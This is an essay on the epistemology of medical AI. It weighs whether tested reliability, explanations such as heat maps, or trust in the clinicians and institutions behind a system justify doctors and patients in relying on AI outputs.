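A purely externalist theory of justification seems open to an objection. Suppose two hospitals buy the same classifier, which detects 94% of cancers. One tests it on 5,000 lesions, and the other buys it untested because its managers like the salesman. The theory implies that dermatologists at both hospitals are justified in believing the classifier's labels, although those at the second would have believed a useless classifier just as readily.

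Ferrario and Loi point out that computational reliabilism doesn't have this consequence. They think externalism is distinctive because it allows people to rely on systems whose reliability hasn't been tested, which Durán and Formanek do not recommend. Someone who thinks a justified belief requires reasons can accept test results as reasons.

Durán seems to use "externalist" in another sense. He contrasts his theory with transparency, whose advocates look for justification inside the algorithm. Test results and a track record lie outside the algorithm, and a dermatologist can know about both.

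Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, describe the theory as a hybrid that requires the process to be reliable and people to give reasons for thinking it is. Few doctors can run a validation study, so Schmidt and Blatt expect most users to depend on certification by institutions. A doctor who does so trusts a system because somebody competent has tested it, and the strength of that reason depends on the institution that did the testing.

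In *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, Ferrario (2024) asks what would justify a doctor's confidence in an AI system as a whole. He imagines a physician using a system that classifies images of bone fractures. The physician is sure the system won't break down, because it has run for months without interruption, but doubts its accuracy, because it has recently mislabelled some images. Since "trustworthy" or "not trustworthy" is too crude to describe this physician's view, Ferrario uses credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1.

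A credence is vindicated if it equals the objective probability that the system is trustworthy. Suppose a company installs copies of a system in many hospitals and sets a minimum standard for accuracy, safety and so on. Some time later, each copy has an 80% chance of still meeting the standard. A physician whose credence is 0.8 is vindicated, but she may have been guessing. Her credence is justified only if it results from a way of assessing the system that tends to produce credences close to the objective probability:

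|credence − objective probability| ≤ ε

If ε is 0.1, any credence from 0.7 to 0.9 is close enough. A physician who reads audits will probably meet this condition more often than one who judges the system by how polished the screen looks.

Ferrario's account is useful because it applies the test of reliability to the doctor's way of judging the system, whereas computational reliabilism applies it to the algorithm. But nobody knows the objective probability, so researchers would have to estimate it from the system's history of retraining and malfunctions. Ferrario accepts that his account has the usual limitations of externalism. A physician could satisfy it without any idea that her way of judging systems was good.

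### A test that is 90% accurate and usually wrong

"Most of the time" is too vague a standard for medicine. Suppose a test for a disease has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a screening programme uses it on 1,000 people, 10 of whom have the disease. The test flags 9 of these 10, but also 99 of the 990 healthy people. Only 9 of the 108 positive results, or about 8%, are correct.

A specialist clinic uses the same test on 1,000 patients, of whom 200 (20%) have the disease. Here the test flags 180 of the 200 and 80 of the other 800, so 180 of the 260 positive results are right, or about 69%. The general formula for the chance that a positive result is right is:

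(sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In both places the test gives the correct answer for 900 people out of 1,000. But in the screening programme, 11 out of 12 positive results are wrong, compared with only one in 892 negative results. A doctor there therefore has good reason to accept negative results with little checking, but no reason to do the same with positive ones. A program that always answered "healthy" would be useless, yet its accuracy in the screening programme would be 99%, higher than the test's 90%.

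Reliability must therefore belong to a particular kind of result in a particular population. Schmidt and Blatt argue that it also depends on the user. They object that Durán and Formanek attribute reliability to the computation alone, although the theory is about beliefs, which people form by interpreting the computer's output. One doctor in the screening programme may conclude from a positive result that the patient is ill. Another, who knows how rare the disease is, may conclude that the patient has an 8% chance of having it. Both doctors saw the same result, but the first doctor's conclusions will usually be false, while the second's estimates will be accurate.

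How a model is used matters as well. London denies that the pneumonia models were biased when they gave patients with asthma a low risk of death. They correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and a hospital could use such a prediction to find patients who need more than the usual care. Nobody had shown that the prediction was a safe guide to sending people home. London is right, but his distinction protects patients only if the hospital notices that these are different tasks. A trial in which doctors used the model to decide whom to admit would have exposed the problem, but perhaps only after patients with asthma had died.

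*Response* (2026), a reply to Durán and Jongsma in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, accuses them of treating AI and machine learning as one uniform thing and of ignoring the methods that economists and biostatisticians already have for dealing with uncertainty and working out causes. It calls for rigorous validation, published performance figures and proper causal analysis. Because the remedy is better testing, the reply criticizes Durán and Jongsma's version of the view more than the view itself.

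Still, the point about causes exposes a weakness in the four indicators. Suppose doctors used to give the strongest doses of chemotherapy to the fittest patients, who also lived longest. Dose-AI might match the old records very well but wrongly recommend strong doses for everyone.

### Is this patient one of the errors?

Suppose the dermatologist's hospital has done all this testing properly, and she knows that the classifier correctly classifies 95% of the lesions her clinic sees. It will still be wrong about roughly 50 of the next 1,000, and she can't tell from the 95% figure whether the lesion in front of her is one of them.

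Much of medicine has this problem. Blood tests have error rates, and nothing in a wrong result shows that it is wrong. A test that is right 95% of the time can still justify 95% confidence in a result, and doctors often have to act on less. If the objection is that the dermatologist can't be certain, it applies to almost everything she does.

But she knows more about her patient than which clinic he attends. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 lesions in the hospital's test were on scarred skin, and the classifier was right about only 68 of those (68%), compared with 882 of the other 900 (98%). If her patient's lesion is on a scar, 68% is a much better guide than the overall 95%.

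Someone who thinks tested reliability is enough can accept this. The hospital should report separate results for scarred skin, which requires more data but no explanations. But the dermatologist can keep adding facts about her patient. He also takes drugs that suppress his immune system. Perhaps only 20 lesions in the test came from people who had scars and took these drugs, and the classifier was right about 18 of them. That is 90%, but with so few cases the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. If she adds his age and his rare skin condition, the test may include nobody like him.

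Reliabilism faces what philosophers call the generality problem. Every output belongs to many groups of cases, each with its own error rate, and reliabilism has no rule for choosing which group to use. The cases in a narrow group are more like the patient's, but there are fewer of them from which to estimate the error rate.

Drugs raise the same problem. London observes that patients in the clinic often differ from those in drug trials, and that doctors have to judge how age, sex or other illnesses will change a drug's effects. They do this without knowing exactly how accurate their judgements are. Even so, testing a classifier doesn't eliminate a hospital's need for such judgements.

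The system could help by estimating the uncertainty of its output for each case. For example, developers can train several versions of a classifier and check whether they classify a lesion the same way. Grote recommended this kind of uncertainty estimate in his commentary, and Durán and Jongsma accepted it as a further indicator of reliability, though not as sufficient by itself.

Suppose the classifier marks 100 of 1,000 lesions as uncertain and refers them to a dermatologist. It would have labeled only 70 of these correctly. Of the 900 it labels itself, it gets 880 right, or nearly 98%. If dermatologists get 85 of the uncertain cases right, total mistakes fall from 50 to 35.

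This is an improvement, but the classifier was confident about 20 of the remaining mistakes. The uncertainty estimates also need testing, and a classifier may be confidently wrong about a kind of lesion it has never seen. The dermatologist now has a better estimate for her patient's case, but it is still an average over many cases.

The best argument for explanations here is that they might alert her to a problem with a particular output. Suppose a colleague drew around the lesion in ink before photographing it, and the heat map shows that the ink drove the malignant label. She then has a specific reason to doubt this output, although the classifier's record is as good as ever. The hospital could have given her the same warning by testing the classifier on inked lesions, but only if someone had thought to do so, as with the asthma rule.

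But explanations can mislead too. A heat map may highlight ink that didn't affect the classifier's label, or a doctor may reject a correct label because the map looks odd to her. Suppose that, over 1,000 lesions, heat maps lead dermatologists to overturn 20 of the classifier's 50 mistakes and 30 of its 950 correct labels. They would end up with 60 mistakes instead of 50, so the maps would have made the diagnoses less accurate.

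Only testing can therefore show how reliably doctors identify the errors when they use explanations. The individual-case objection refutes the view that one accuracy figure settles how far to trust every output, but it does not show that explanations provide the missing information about individual outputs.

Sometimes the dermatologist can catch an error without an explanation because she has information that the classifier lacks. If she knows that the patient scratched the mole yesterday, she may be able to discount a label based on a photograph of its ragged edge. She needs to know what information went into the system and how good it was, but not how the system processed it. Similarly, Durán and Jongsma think physicians should at least understand the input data and its quality, and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable. They agree with another commentator, Lang, that physicians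 needn't also be programmers.

### From a justified belief to a justified decision

Durán and Jongsma think a doctor needs more than a justified belief in an output before she may act on it. They describe an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis. If the predicted risk is raised, some doctors will give antibiotics at once. Others will wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Both groups may believe the prediction and put safety first, but they disagree about which danger is worse, and a more reliable algorithm wouldn't settle that.

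Durán and Jongsma call justified belief necessary but not sufficient for acting on a result. Their claim is plausible only if the belief can be about a risk. In the screening programme, a positive result may justify another test even though it doesn't justify believing that the patient is ill. If missing the disease does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary second test, the second test is worthwhile whenever the chance of disease is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. The patient's 8% chance is well above that, but far too low to justify chemotherapy.

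Schmidt and Blatt object that computational reliabilism sets no threshold for how often a process must be right to count as reliable. They argue that the threshold should depend on the moral stakes. A hospital could then use a system to decide who gets a second test but refuse to use it to decide who gets surgery.

In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) argues that medical decisions made with AI support often require explanations. He uses the term "Validation View" for the position that validation is enough. He points out that evidence-based medicine combines research evidence with clinical expertise and the patient's values, and that doctors are supposed to share decisions with patients. He borrows an example from Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch in which a black box recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed.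 Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate and list the side effects, but can't explain why this treatment is more likely to succeed than the others.

The woman does need more than an accuracy figure. She probably most needs to know how her chances of survival and recurrence differ between the treatments, and trials could show this even if nobody could explain the system's ranking. An account of which inputs led the system to rank the operation first might tell her nothing about those chances. Durán and Jongsma similarly say that physicians must be able to explain the implications of the treatments, not the algorithm.

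Holm also argues that statistics alone can never determine what to do for a particular patient. He imagines a patient, Hannah, who might refuse a treatment because it would stop her doing something she loves. He is right, but even a perfect explanation of the output wouldn't include Hannah's values. His case is narrower than it first appears, because he accepts that a doctor may sometimes be justified in deferring to a system simply because tests have shown it is accurate. He requires explanations where doctor and patient share the decision.

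Prince and Savulescu give accuracy a more central place. They think using a black box can be justifiable only if it is at least as accurate as doctors, and that it will probably need at least one other consideration in its favour. One is urgency, since an emergency doctor may have no time to discuss reasons. Another is the kind of decision, as they are more willing to accept a black box for diagnosis than for choosing who receives a donated liver, which depends on fairness as well as on who would survive. They also consider bias, whether a human reviews the output, and whether the patient would otherwise have little access to healthcare, as in some remote areas.

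Prince and Savulescu describe a woman who has had pelvic pain for ten years. A black box recommends a treatment plan that substantially reduces pain in 70% of patients, but it can't explain why the medication works. Her doctor prefers an option that has an explanation but only a 50% chance of helping. Prince and Savulescu think the doctor should let her choose, and that after years without answers she might reasonably prefer the option with an explanation. That seems right, but the missing explanation is about why the medication works, so she would face the same choice if one of the doctor's colleagues had recommended it.

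In their other main case, a black box predicts that a woman has a 70% chance of a heart attack within three months and recommends beta blockers. Her doctor agrees, and justifies the advice by pointing to her age, jaw pain, swollen ankles and wheezing. Prince and Savulescu think this makes the decision justifiable even though nobody knows how the system reached its prediction. But if those signs were enough to justify the prescription, the doctor hardly needed the AI. If they weren't, the doctor has left out the main reason for prescribing the drug, that a well-tested system put the risk at 70%.

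## The view that AI can be relied on but not trusted

Several philosophers hold that a doctor cannot trust an AI system, because people can trust only agents. They reject an assumption shared by people who demand explanations and people who are satisfied with test results, who disagree about what would justify such trust but agree that it is possible. These philosophers accept that a classifier may be highly reliable and that a dermatologist may have excellent reasons to act on its labels. But in their sense of the word, trust is more than relying on something with little checking.

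### Disappointment and betrayal

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust, which can end in betrayal, from mere reliance, which can end only in disappointment. Someone who misses a flight because his alarm clock stopped overnight will be annoyed, but he may feel betrayed if a friend had promised to wake him and didn't bother. Richard Holton later described trust as relying on someone with a readiness to feel betrayed if she lets you down and grateful if she doesn't.

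In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (2020), Hatherley uses two examples to draw a similar distinction between relying on someone and trusting them. Stan, a burglar, has watched Jane leave her house at nine and return at seven in the evening every Monday for a month, and he plans to break in next Monday. He relies on her to go out, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her to. Brendan, who has a chronic illness, is in more pain than usual and makes an appointment with the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years. He relies on her to help, and he also trusts her.

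Philosophers disagree about what Brendan's attitude has that Stan's lacks. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) call it the "extra factor", Katherine Hawley's neutral term, and survey the candidates. Suppose a dermatologist has told a patient that she will phone on Friday with his biopsy result. On Baier's account, he trusts her if he relies on her goodwill towards him. Karen Jones adds that he expects her to be moved to call by the thought that he is counting on her. Russell Hardin holds that the patient must believe she takes his interests into account because they are his. On Hawley's account, he need only rely on her to keep a commitment, so he could trust a cold but conscientious doctor.

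Each of the four accounts has trouble with some cases. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025) mentions Holton's confidence trickster, who relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. But all four require the trusted party to have motives or commitments, and a classifier seems to have neither.

### Hatherley's argument

Hatherley concludes that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy. It has no motives, so it has no goodwill towards patients, and it cannot have obligations. If it misses a cancer and the patient dies, people may blame the designers, the doctor or the hospital, but it would make no sense to blame the software. Hatherley compares AI with the sun, which everyone expects to rise tomorrow but nobody trusts in the ordinary sense.

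The second half of the argument is about patients. If AI remained a tool like a stethoscope, they would keep trusting the doctor who interprets it. But developers want AI to outperform doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatments. If they succeed, Hatherley thinks, doctors will be obliged to defer to it, and patients will depend on the judgement of something they cannot trust. This was largely a forecast in 2020, when Hatherley noted that a review of 31,587 articles had found only 14 that compared doctors and deep-learning systems on the same test cases.

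He thinks patients would lose a relationship that is valuable in itself, in which a sick and vulnerable person depends on someone with a duty to act for the patient's good. They might also get worse care, because patients who trust their doctors are more willing to reveal sensitive information and stick to their treatment.

Hatherley's claim that deferring to AI erodes patients' trust in their doctors needs more support. A patient whose doctor orders a blood test already depends on a machine for the result, but he trusts her to choose the right test, tell him the result honestly and notice if it makes no sense. She can do all this with an AI's output too. Hatherley's worry applies mainly to a doctor who can only read the AI's recommendation aloud, because her patient has little else to trust her to do.

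In interviews for *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, patients based their trust in AI on earlier good experiences with health professionals and on those professionals' expertise and accountability. One man mentioned his hernia, knee and shoulder operations. Trust in people seems to have come first and then extended to the technology. This is somewhat reassuring, but the interviews don't show what would happen if doctors began simply passing on the AI's decisions.

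Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, responds more bluntly with "so what". Mainz accepts that AI cannot be trustworthy if trust requires motives, but argues that people mostly care whether it is accurate and consistent. He compares complaining that AI is untrustworthy to complaining that a vintage sports car doesn't love you back. This seems right about the dermatologist's choice between a biopsy and sending the patient home, since goodwill in the classifier would not make its label more likely to be correct. But it doesn't answer the worry about the patient's relationship with his doctor.

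Mainz also rejects Hatherley's claim that trusting someone gives that person an obligation. He imagines a Jehovah's Witness, Smith, who will survive surgery only with a blood transfusion from his daughter. Smith refuses it and trusts his doctor not to tell his atheist wife that it was an option. The doctor says nothing and Smith dies. Mainz thinks it implausible that Smith's trust morally obliged the doctor to stay silent. If the doctor did have a moral duty of confidentiality, it would come from his profession, and he would owe it even to a patient who distrusted him. Hatherley can give up the claim without much loss, because his case against trusting AI needs only the premise that whoever is trusted must be capable of having obligations, whatever creates them.

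### Ryan on blame

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) criticises the European Commission's expert group on AI for proposing that people should trust the technology itself, as well as the people and organisations behind it. Ryan divides trust into five components. The person who trusts has confidence that the other party will do something, believes that party is competent to do it, is vulnerable if it goes wrong, may feel betrayed if the other party fails her, and has some view of the other party's motives.

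What Ryan calls the rational account treats trust as a calculation about what someone will do. On this account, a patient can trust an AI system, because the patient can have confidence in it, think it competent and be vulnerable to its mistakes. Ryan replies that this is just reliance. Affective accounts of trust also require goodwill and normative accounts require a commitment, and AI has neither. He doesn't conclude that people should distrust AI, because there are many ways to rely on something without trusting or distrusting it.

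Ryan also thinks calling AI trustworthy is harmful because it treats a machine as a moral agent and draws attention away from the people responsible for it. Hatherley (2023) adds in *Data over dialogue* that doctors may be tempted to use a system's output to avoid blame, and that patients will be reluctant to trust doctors who seem unaccountable.

It is hard to tell how much harm the word "trust" itself does. When a classifier misses a melanoma, responsibility may be unclear because a company built the system, a hospital bought it and a doctor followed it, even if all three only ever called it "reliable". The danger of treating software as a person is probably greater with language models. Ryan was writing about systems built for limited tasks, and Mainz could still describe medical AI in 2023 as an advanced statistical model. A patient who asks a language model about a lump may now get a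 reply that sounds kind and concerned. That tone is poor evidence of goodwill, since a company can train a model to sound kind for commercial reasons.

### Reliance that somebody enforces

Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021), in *Before and beyond trust*, also prefer reliance to trust, but for a different reason. They argue that governments shouldn't ask the public to trust the technology companies entering healthcare, even though a company, which can make and break promises, is something people can trust or distrust. Trusting someone means making oneself vulnerable by depending on their goodwill, so the public would be accepting that these companies are free to honour or betray its trust.

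Their main example is care.data, an English scheme to reuse family doctors' records for research and other purposes. In 2013 people objected to the loss of privacy and doubted that the companies involved were committed to the public good, and the scheme was eventually withdrawn. Policymakers often cite it as a warning about what happens when the public loses trust. Kerasidou and colleagues think this overlooks the fact that people had reasons for their objections and officials didn't take them seriously.

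They want laws, contracts and independent oversight to make companies' behaviour predictable. A company would then behave well out of self-interest, partly to avoid penalties, and nobody would need to believe in its goodwill. They worried that English law at the time seemed to protect technology companies while making clinicians answerable for defects in the AI they used.

Even if tested reliability is enough, a dermatologist depends on tests that other people have run. Suppose two companies each report a sensitivity of 94% for their software. One also publishes poor results for scarred skin, while the other found similar results and withheld them. The first company is a better source of evidence, and she will depend on its evidence again when it updates the software. To rely sensibly on a machine, she needs either trustworthy people to tell her how well it works or rules that force them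 to tell the truth.

Rules still require some trust, because someone competent and independent has to enforce them. In *Why we should talk about institutional (dis)trustworthiness and medical machine learning*, De Proost and Pozzi (2024) therefore discuss how to repair institutions that have become untrustworthy.

### Can people trust machines after all?

Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò accuse Hatherley of begging the question. They argue that if trust must resemble trust between humans, AI is ruled out from the start because it isn't human. They propose a "simple" kind of trust, which means relying on a system without checking it further. This kind of trust doesn't require the system to have motives.

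In reply, Hatherley uses a psychological theory on which people understand some concepts through typical examples. Linda Coleman and Paul Kay found that people judge whether something is a lie by how closely it resembles a typical lie. Deceiving your wife to hide an affair clearly counts, but it is doubtful whether deceiving her to organise her surprise party does. Typical examples of trust are between people, so Hatherley thinks it is fair to start with those, and he thinks relying on AI is too unlike them to count as trust. The theory justifies his starting point, but it also implies that the concept of trust has no sharp boundary. That makes it hard to show that talk of trusting AI is incoherent and not just a loose use of the word.

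His burglar example is a better objection to simple trust. If Stan decides he has watched Jane long enough and stops checking, he still doesn't trust her the way Brendan trusts his doctor. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò could accept this and say they are describing something else, which is useful to study in its own right.

*Intentional machines* (2022), by Georg Starke and colleagues, tries to show that AI has something like the missing motives. They borrow Bruno Latour's example of a key once common in Berlin apartment buildings. After unlocking the front door, a tenant could get the key back only by pushing it through the lock and locking the door from the other side. The key helped make tenants lock up, so in a weak sense it was an agent that carried out somebody's intention. Starke and colleagues think AI similarly carries its developers' intentions, and that users should judge these as well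 as its reliability and competence.

Hatherley answers that a carpenter may build a table to impress his family, but the table has no wish to impress anyone. This is convincing, yet Starke and colleagues are right that intentions matter. Hatherley himself cites a warning that companies could program decision-support systems to increase profits from certain drugs without doctors noticing. Such a system might diagnose accurately and still recommend the company's drug whenever two treatments were about equally good. A doctor who discovered this could reasonably feel betrayed by the company, though not by the software.

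In Philip Nickel's account, as Durán and Pozzi describe it, a doctor trusts an AI system when she gives it discretion, meaning limited authority to settle a question, because she expects that it will answer well and that it ought to. For example, she might let a system estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery. She is entitled to expect good estimates because that is what the system is for, but the people who built and installed it have the duty to make sure the estimates are good. Nickel says that she trusts these people *through* the system. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, which adopts a similar definition, points out that a doctor who checks every recommendation against current guidelines doesn't trust the system, since she has kept the decision for herself.

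Hatherley objects that an automatic pencil sharpener also ought to work, yet nobody trusts it. This misses half of Nickel's definition, because nobody uses a sharpener to settle a question. A thermometer would be a harder case for Nickel, since people do use it that way. Hatherley also objects that Nickel has described trust in developers, not in AI. Nickel leaves room for that reading, and if it is right, the two disagree about little except the word "trust". Both think that a doctor relies on the system and that people must be accountable for it.

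Durán and Pozzi see a difficulty for any view that places all the trust in developers, because some systems keep learning after release and their developers may be unable to foresee a particular mistake. That may excuse a developer from blame for the mistake, but it is a weaker excuse for releasing a system that could change unpredictably or for failing to monitor it.

### What depends on the answer

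If people can trust only other people, explanations can support trust only by providing evidence about developers, hospitals and clinicians. For example, a heat map that highlighted ink around a lesion might make the dermatologist suspect that the developers were careless with their training photographs. If the company had warned hospitals about ink before anyone complained, she would have evidence that it looks for its own mistakes and admits them. For this purpose, a frank account of the training data and failed tests may be more useful than heat maps.

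If trust is a form of reliance, whether it is justified depends on evidence, so an explanation helps only if it gives the dermatologist better evidence about whether the classifier is right. Ferrario, who has defended trust in AI for years, now treats reliance as the basic idea and trust as a property of it. He accepts that trust may matter less in people's dealings with AI than many had thought.

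Having the right reasons for following an AI's advice matters on either view. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* describes a patient who follows a good system's advice merely because the system is convenient to use. He does well this time, but the same habit would lead him to follow a bad system's advice.

Replacing "trust" with "reliance" would also leave most of the practical questions unchanged. A doctor who merely relies on a classifier still needs to know whether its explanations are faithful, whether they help her catch its errors and whether its accuracy will last. Her patient can still ask what she, the hospital and the company owe him.

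## The view that explanations support trust in the clinician who uses AI, not in the AI

A patient whose dermatologist uses an AI classifier seldom deals with the classifier himself, so he depends on what she does with its output. Ferrario and Loi build their account of explanations on this fact. They argue that an explanation is unlikely to justify the dermatologist in trusting the classifier, but it may justify the patient in trusting the diagnosis she reaches with the classifier's help, because the explanation can show her when the classifier is wrong.

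### Justified belief, warranted trust and monitoring

For Ferrario and Loi, good trust in an AI starts with a justified belief that the AI is trustworthy. They take their account of justification from computational reliabilism, so at this stage trustworthiness is much the same as reliability. They suggest that a physician could form this belief by comparing the AI's diagnoses with those she would have made alone. They don't mention that this method can't show that the AI is better than she is, because she would count its correct disagreements as mistakes.

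*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) calls trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so a justified belief is not enough. The paper gives the example of someone who trusts a model because its interface looks good. Companies with large budgets tend to make both good interfaces and good models, so this person will often trust good models. But if somebody secretly made the model worse, the interface would look the same and the person would trust the model as much as before. The trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model is excellent.

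Jacovi and colleagues turn this into an experiment. Researchers measure how much people trust a system, make the system better or worse, and measure again. The more the trust changes, the more of it was warranted. The people must have something to lose if the system fails, because otherwise the experiment doesn't measure trust. Researchers must also specify what people are trusting the system to do, which Jacovi and colleagues call a contract. For example, a dermatologist may trust a classifier to recognise melanomas without trusting it to work equally well on all skin colours.

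Justified trust can be unwarranted. Suppose a hospital mistakenly sends a physician excellent test results for a different AI system, and her own system happens to be just as good. Her belief that her system is good is justified and true, but she would have believed the same of a useless system. Ferrario and Loi give an example of trust that is warranted but unjustified, in which a physician stops checking an AI because a new feature displays summary statistics about its training data. A real property of the system caused her trust, but that property is a poor reason to stop checking.

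They also point out that a causal connection doesn't determine how much trust is appropriate. If a system's accuracy fell from 95% to 60%, a physician who used to check nothing might start checking one case in 50. The drop in accuracy would have reduced her trust, but by far too little.

Ferrario and Loi treat trust as reliance with little or no monitoring, an idea with a long history in philosophy. Baier thought that trusting people involves letting them work without much supervision. Onora O'Neill warned in her 2002 BBC lectures that trying to rebuild public trust through ever tighter controls could endanger it. Mariarosaria Taddeo later applied the idea to software agents, and argued that the less effort an agent puts into supervision, the more it trusts.

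Ferrario, Loi and Viganò had already used this idea to distinguish three kinds of trust. Simple trust requires no belief about trustworthiness, reflective trust is the belief alone, and paradigmatic trust is the belief together with reliance without monitoring. When Ferrario and Loi ask whether explanations foster trust, they mean paradigmatic trust that is both justified and warranted.

### Four physicians

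Their answer takes the form of a definition. Explainability fosters trust in an AI if and only if:

1. it supports a justified belief that the AI is trustworthy, and
2. because of that belief, the user monitors the AI less than she would have done without explanations.

Explanations support the belief only if they provide a good reason for it and help to cause it. The word "because" in the second condition excludes physicians who monitor very little for some other reason. For example, a physician may have read about an AI's excellent test results and still want to check its outputs, but not be free to do so. Her belief is justified, but it isn't why she does no monitoring.

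Ferrario and Loi use four physicians to illustrate how belief and monitoring can combine. The trained physician has used the AI many times, knows what kinds of mistakes it makes and has discussed its workings in depth with the engineers. She justifiably believes it is trustworthy, so she checks it very little. The careful physician also thinks the AI does what its makers promise, but only when supervised by someone who can recognise its obvious errors, so she checks it a lot.

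The naive physician checks as little as the trained one, but only because colleagues praised the AI or because it is easy to use. The sceptical physician started the job a few days ago and has never used the AI. She has no belief that it is trustworthy and checks everything, which is reasonable in her position.

A hospital that only counted checks couldn't tell the trained physician from the naive one, or the careful physician from the sceptical one. To find out whether trust is justified, it would have to ask why each physician checks as much as she does. The careful physician also fits the classification awkwardly. Ferrario and Loi say she believes the AI is trustworthy, but she believes this only of the AI under supervision, so she seems to trust the AI together with a competent user.

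### Why explanations rarely justify less checking

Ferrario and Loi distinguish a physician's interactions with an AI before deployment from those in clinical use. Before deployment, she can try it on test cases, compare its results with those of physicians and learn how it behaves. In clinical use, it produces outputs about patients whose diagnosis nobody knows yet.

They think the evidence of reliability comes from tests, which people can run without explanations. It would be a mistake to consider an explainable model that had succeeded on a few limited datasets more reliable than a black box that had succeeded on many, more varied ones. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, similarly defends Baron's claim that people can appropriately trust unexplainable AI if they have sound inductive evidence for doing so, against Fan's objection that its opacity rules this out.

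A physician who reads an explanation to see whether an AI's output is correct is monitoring the AI. If trust means less monitoring, she is not showing more trust. Even with the explanation, she may still need to talk to the patient, ask a colleague, or find out from an engineer whether the training data were biased. Ferrario and Loi conclude that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a justified reduction in monitoring. Some physicians may check less after seeing explanations, but Ferrario and Loi think these physicians would have no good reason to.

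Their position seems to have become stricter while they worked on it. Pedeferri (2021), in *The Meaning of "Explainability Fosters Trust in AI"*, summarises an earlier version, in which explainability could justify a physician's trust in a limited number of cases.

One objection is that checking now may justify trust later. If a physician checks the AI for six months and it does well, she has a reason to check less in the seventh. Ferrario and Loi reply that explanations can increase future trust only if they have led to improvements in the AI, and that tests must then confirm these improvements. But explanations can give some reason for future trust even if nobody has changed the AI. Suppose the physician has read explanations for 500 of her own patients and found that the classifier almost always relied on the lesion. She now has evidence about how it works in her clinic, though that evidence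 may be weak, especially if the explanations are unfaithful.

Jacovi and colleagues are more optimistic about what explanations can do for the user. They distinguish trust based on a system's behaviour, such as its test results, from trust based on its reasoning. They compare the first to trusting a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses, and the second to trusting a doctor who cites respectable studies. A user gains trust from a model's reasoning only if she understands how it really reasons and this matches her idea of good reasoning. A layperson may therefore gain nothing from even a simple decision tree on a specialist subject. A dermatologist could gain more, since she knows what a melanoma looks like.

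They also describe a model that performs no better than guessing overall, but is right more often for some kinds of cases than for others. An explanation that revealed this pattern would let the user predict when the model was likely to be right. She could then check those cases less and the others more. Ferrario and Loi answer that the explanation has at best made her use of the model more reliable, not the model itself, so it is no longer clear whether the thing to trust is the model or the model as she uses it.

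This is true, but she may still trust the model more than before. In the favourable cases, she now has a reason to rely on it with less checking, which is what Ferrario and Loi mean by trust. They could reply that she should first test the model's accuracy in those cases. She should if she can, but she learned which test to run from the explanation.

More generally, their argument shows only that explanations aren't necessary, since people can establish reliability without them. But under the definition, explanations need only support a justified belief, and evidence can support a belief that other evidence would also have justified. The argument that reading explanations is a form of monitoring applies to a doctor who reads one about each patient, but not to one who studied a global explanation once, before the hospital started using the AI.

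### Trusting the clinician and the AI together

The argument changes when the patient decides whether to trust, because he needs to know whether his physician's diagnoses are reliable when she uses the AI, not whether the AI is reliable when nobody checks it. Ferrario and Loi call the clinician-AI pair the AI-user dyad and apply the same definition to it. Explainability fosters a patient's trust in the pair if it supports his justified belief that the pair is trustworthy and he therefore monitors it less, perhaps by not seeking a second opinion.

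Explanations could make the clinician and the AI more reliable as a pair. In Ferrario and Loi's example, an experienced dermatologist disagrees with a classifier about whether a photograph shows skin cancer. She is tempted to ignore the classifier, but she knows that it is more accurate on average than doctors with her experience. She therefore looks at a heat map of the pixels that contributed most to the classifier's answer, and finds that they are far from the lesion. She concludes from her medical knowledge that these pixels are very unlikely to be causally connected to the nature of the lesion, so she follows her own judgement.

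She is monitoring the classifier more, so by Ferrario and Loi's definition she hasn't trusted it more. But if she is right, her patient has avoided a wrong diagnosis. This explains what they call an apparent paradox, that the public can trust AI in medicine only if it can trust at least some users not to trust the AI completely. Patients may have most reason to trust the careful physician, even though she seemed to trust the AI less than her trained colleague did.

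A heat map that highlights ink around a lesion, or pixels far from it, can give a dermatologist reason to doubt that output, even if the classifier has an excellent record. But the dermatologist has to be right that the distant pixels are irrelevant. They might show sun-damaged skin, which is a sign of higher cancer risk. A hospital could determine whether such heat maps justify doubt by collecting past cases with similar ones and checking how often the classifier was right.

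The example also favours explanations more than many real cases would. If the map had highlighted the edge of the lesion, it would not have helped her settle her disagreement with a system that is usually better than she is.

Mattioli and Pelillo likewise want patients to trust physicians to interpret AI outputs responsibly. But they think physicians must also trust AI tools to reason reliably and transparently, and institutions must trust that the tools will fit into care without compromising professional standards. Ferrario and Loi would agree that physicians should have reliable tools, but would deny that the transparency of a tool's reasoning is what entitles a physician to check it less.

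Ferrario and Loi consider the objection that a patient seems to have a reason to trust an AI itself, whoever uses it, if he learns that developers used explanations to examine it and improve its accuracy before release. They reply that explanations may have made the faults easier to find, but tests of the finished AI can establish its reliability without them. Similarly, a drug trial is equally good evidence whether chemists designed the drug from a theory or found it by accident.

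The reply works only if the tests can detect the faults that the developers corrected. Tests on hospital records wouldn't have detected the fault in the pneumonia model, which gave patients with asthma a low risk of death. Removing the asthma term would have made the model safer for deciding whom to send home, but might have made its results on those records slightly worse. Knowing that doctors had inspected and corrected the model would have given someone a reason to trust it that the test results didn't.

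### Is trust the absence of checking?

Much of Ferrario and Loi's argument depends on their definition of trust, and cases that don't fit it well are easy to find. A surgeon may trust an anaesthetist completely and still go through a safety checklist with him because the hospital requires it. A doctor may read an explanation out of curiosity or to learn, without doubting the output.

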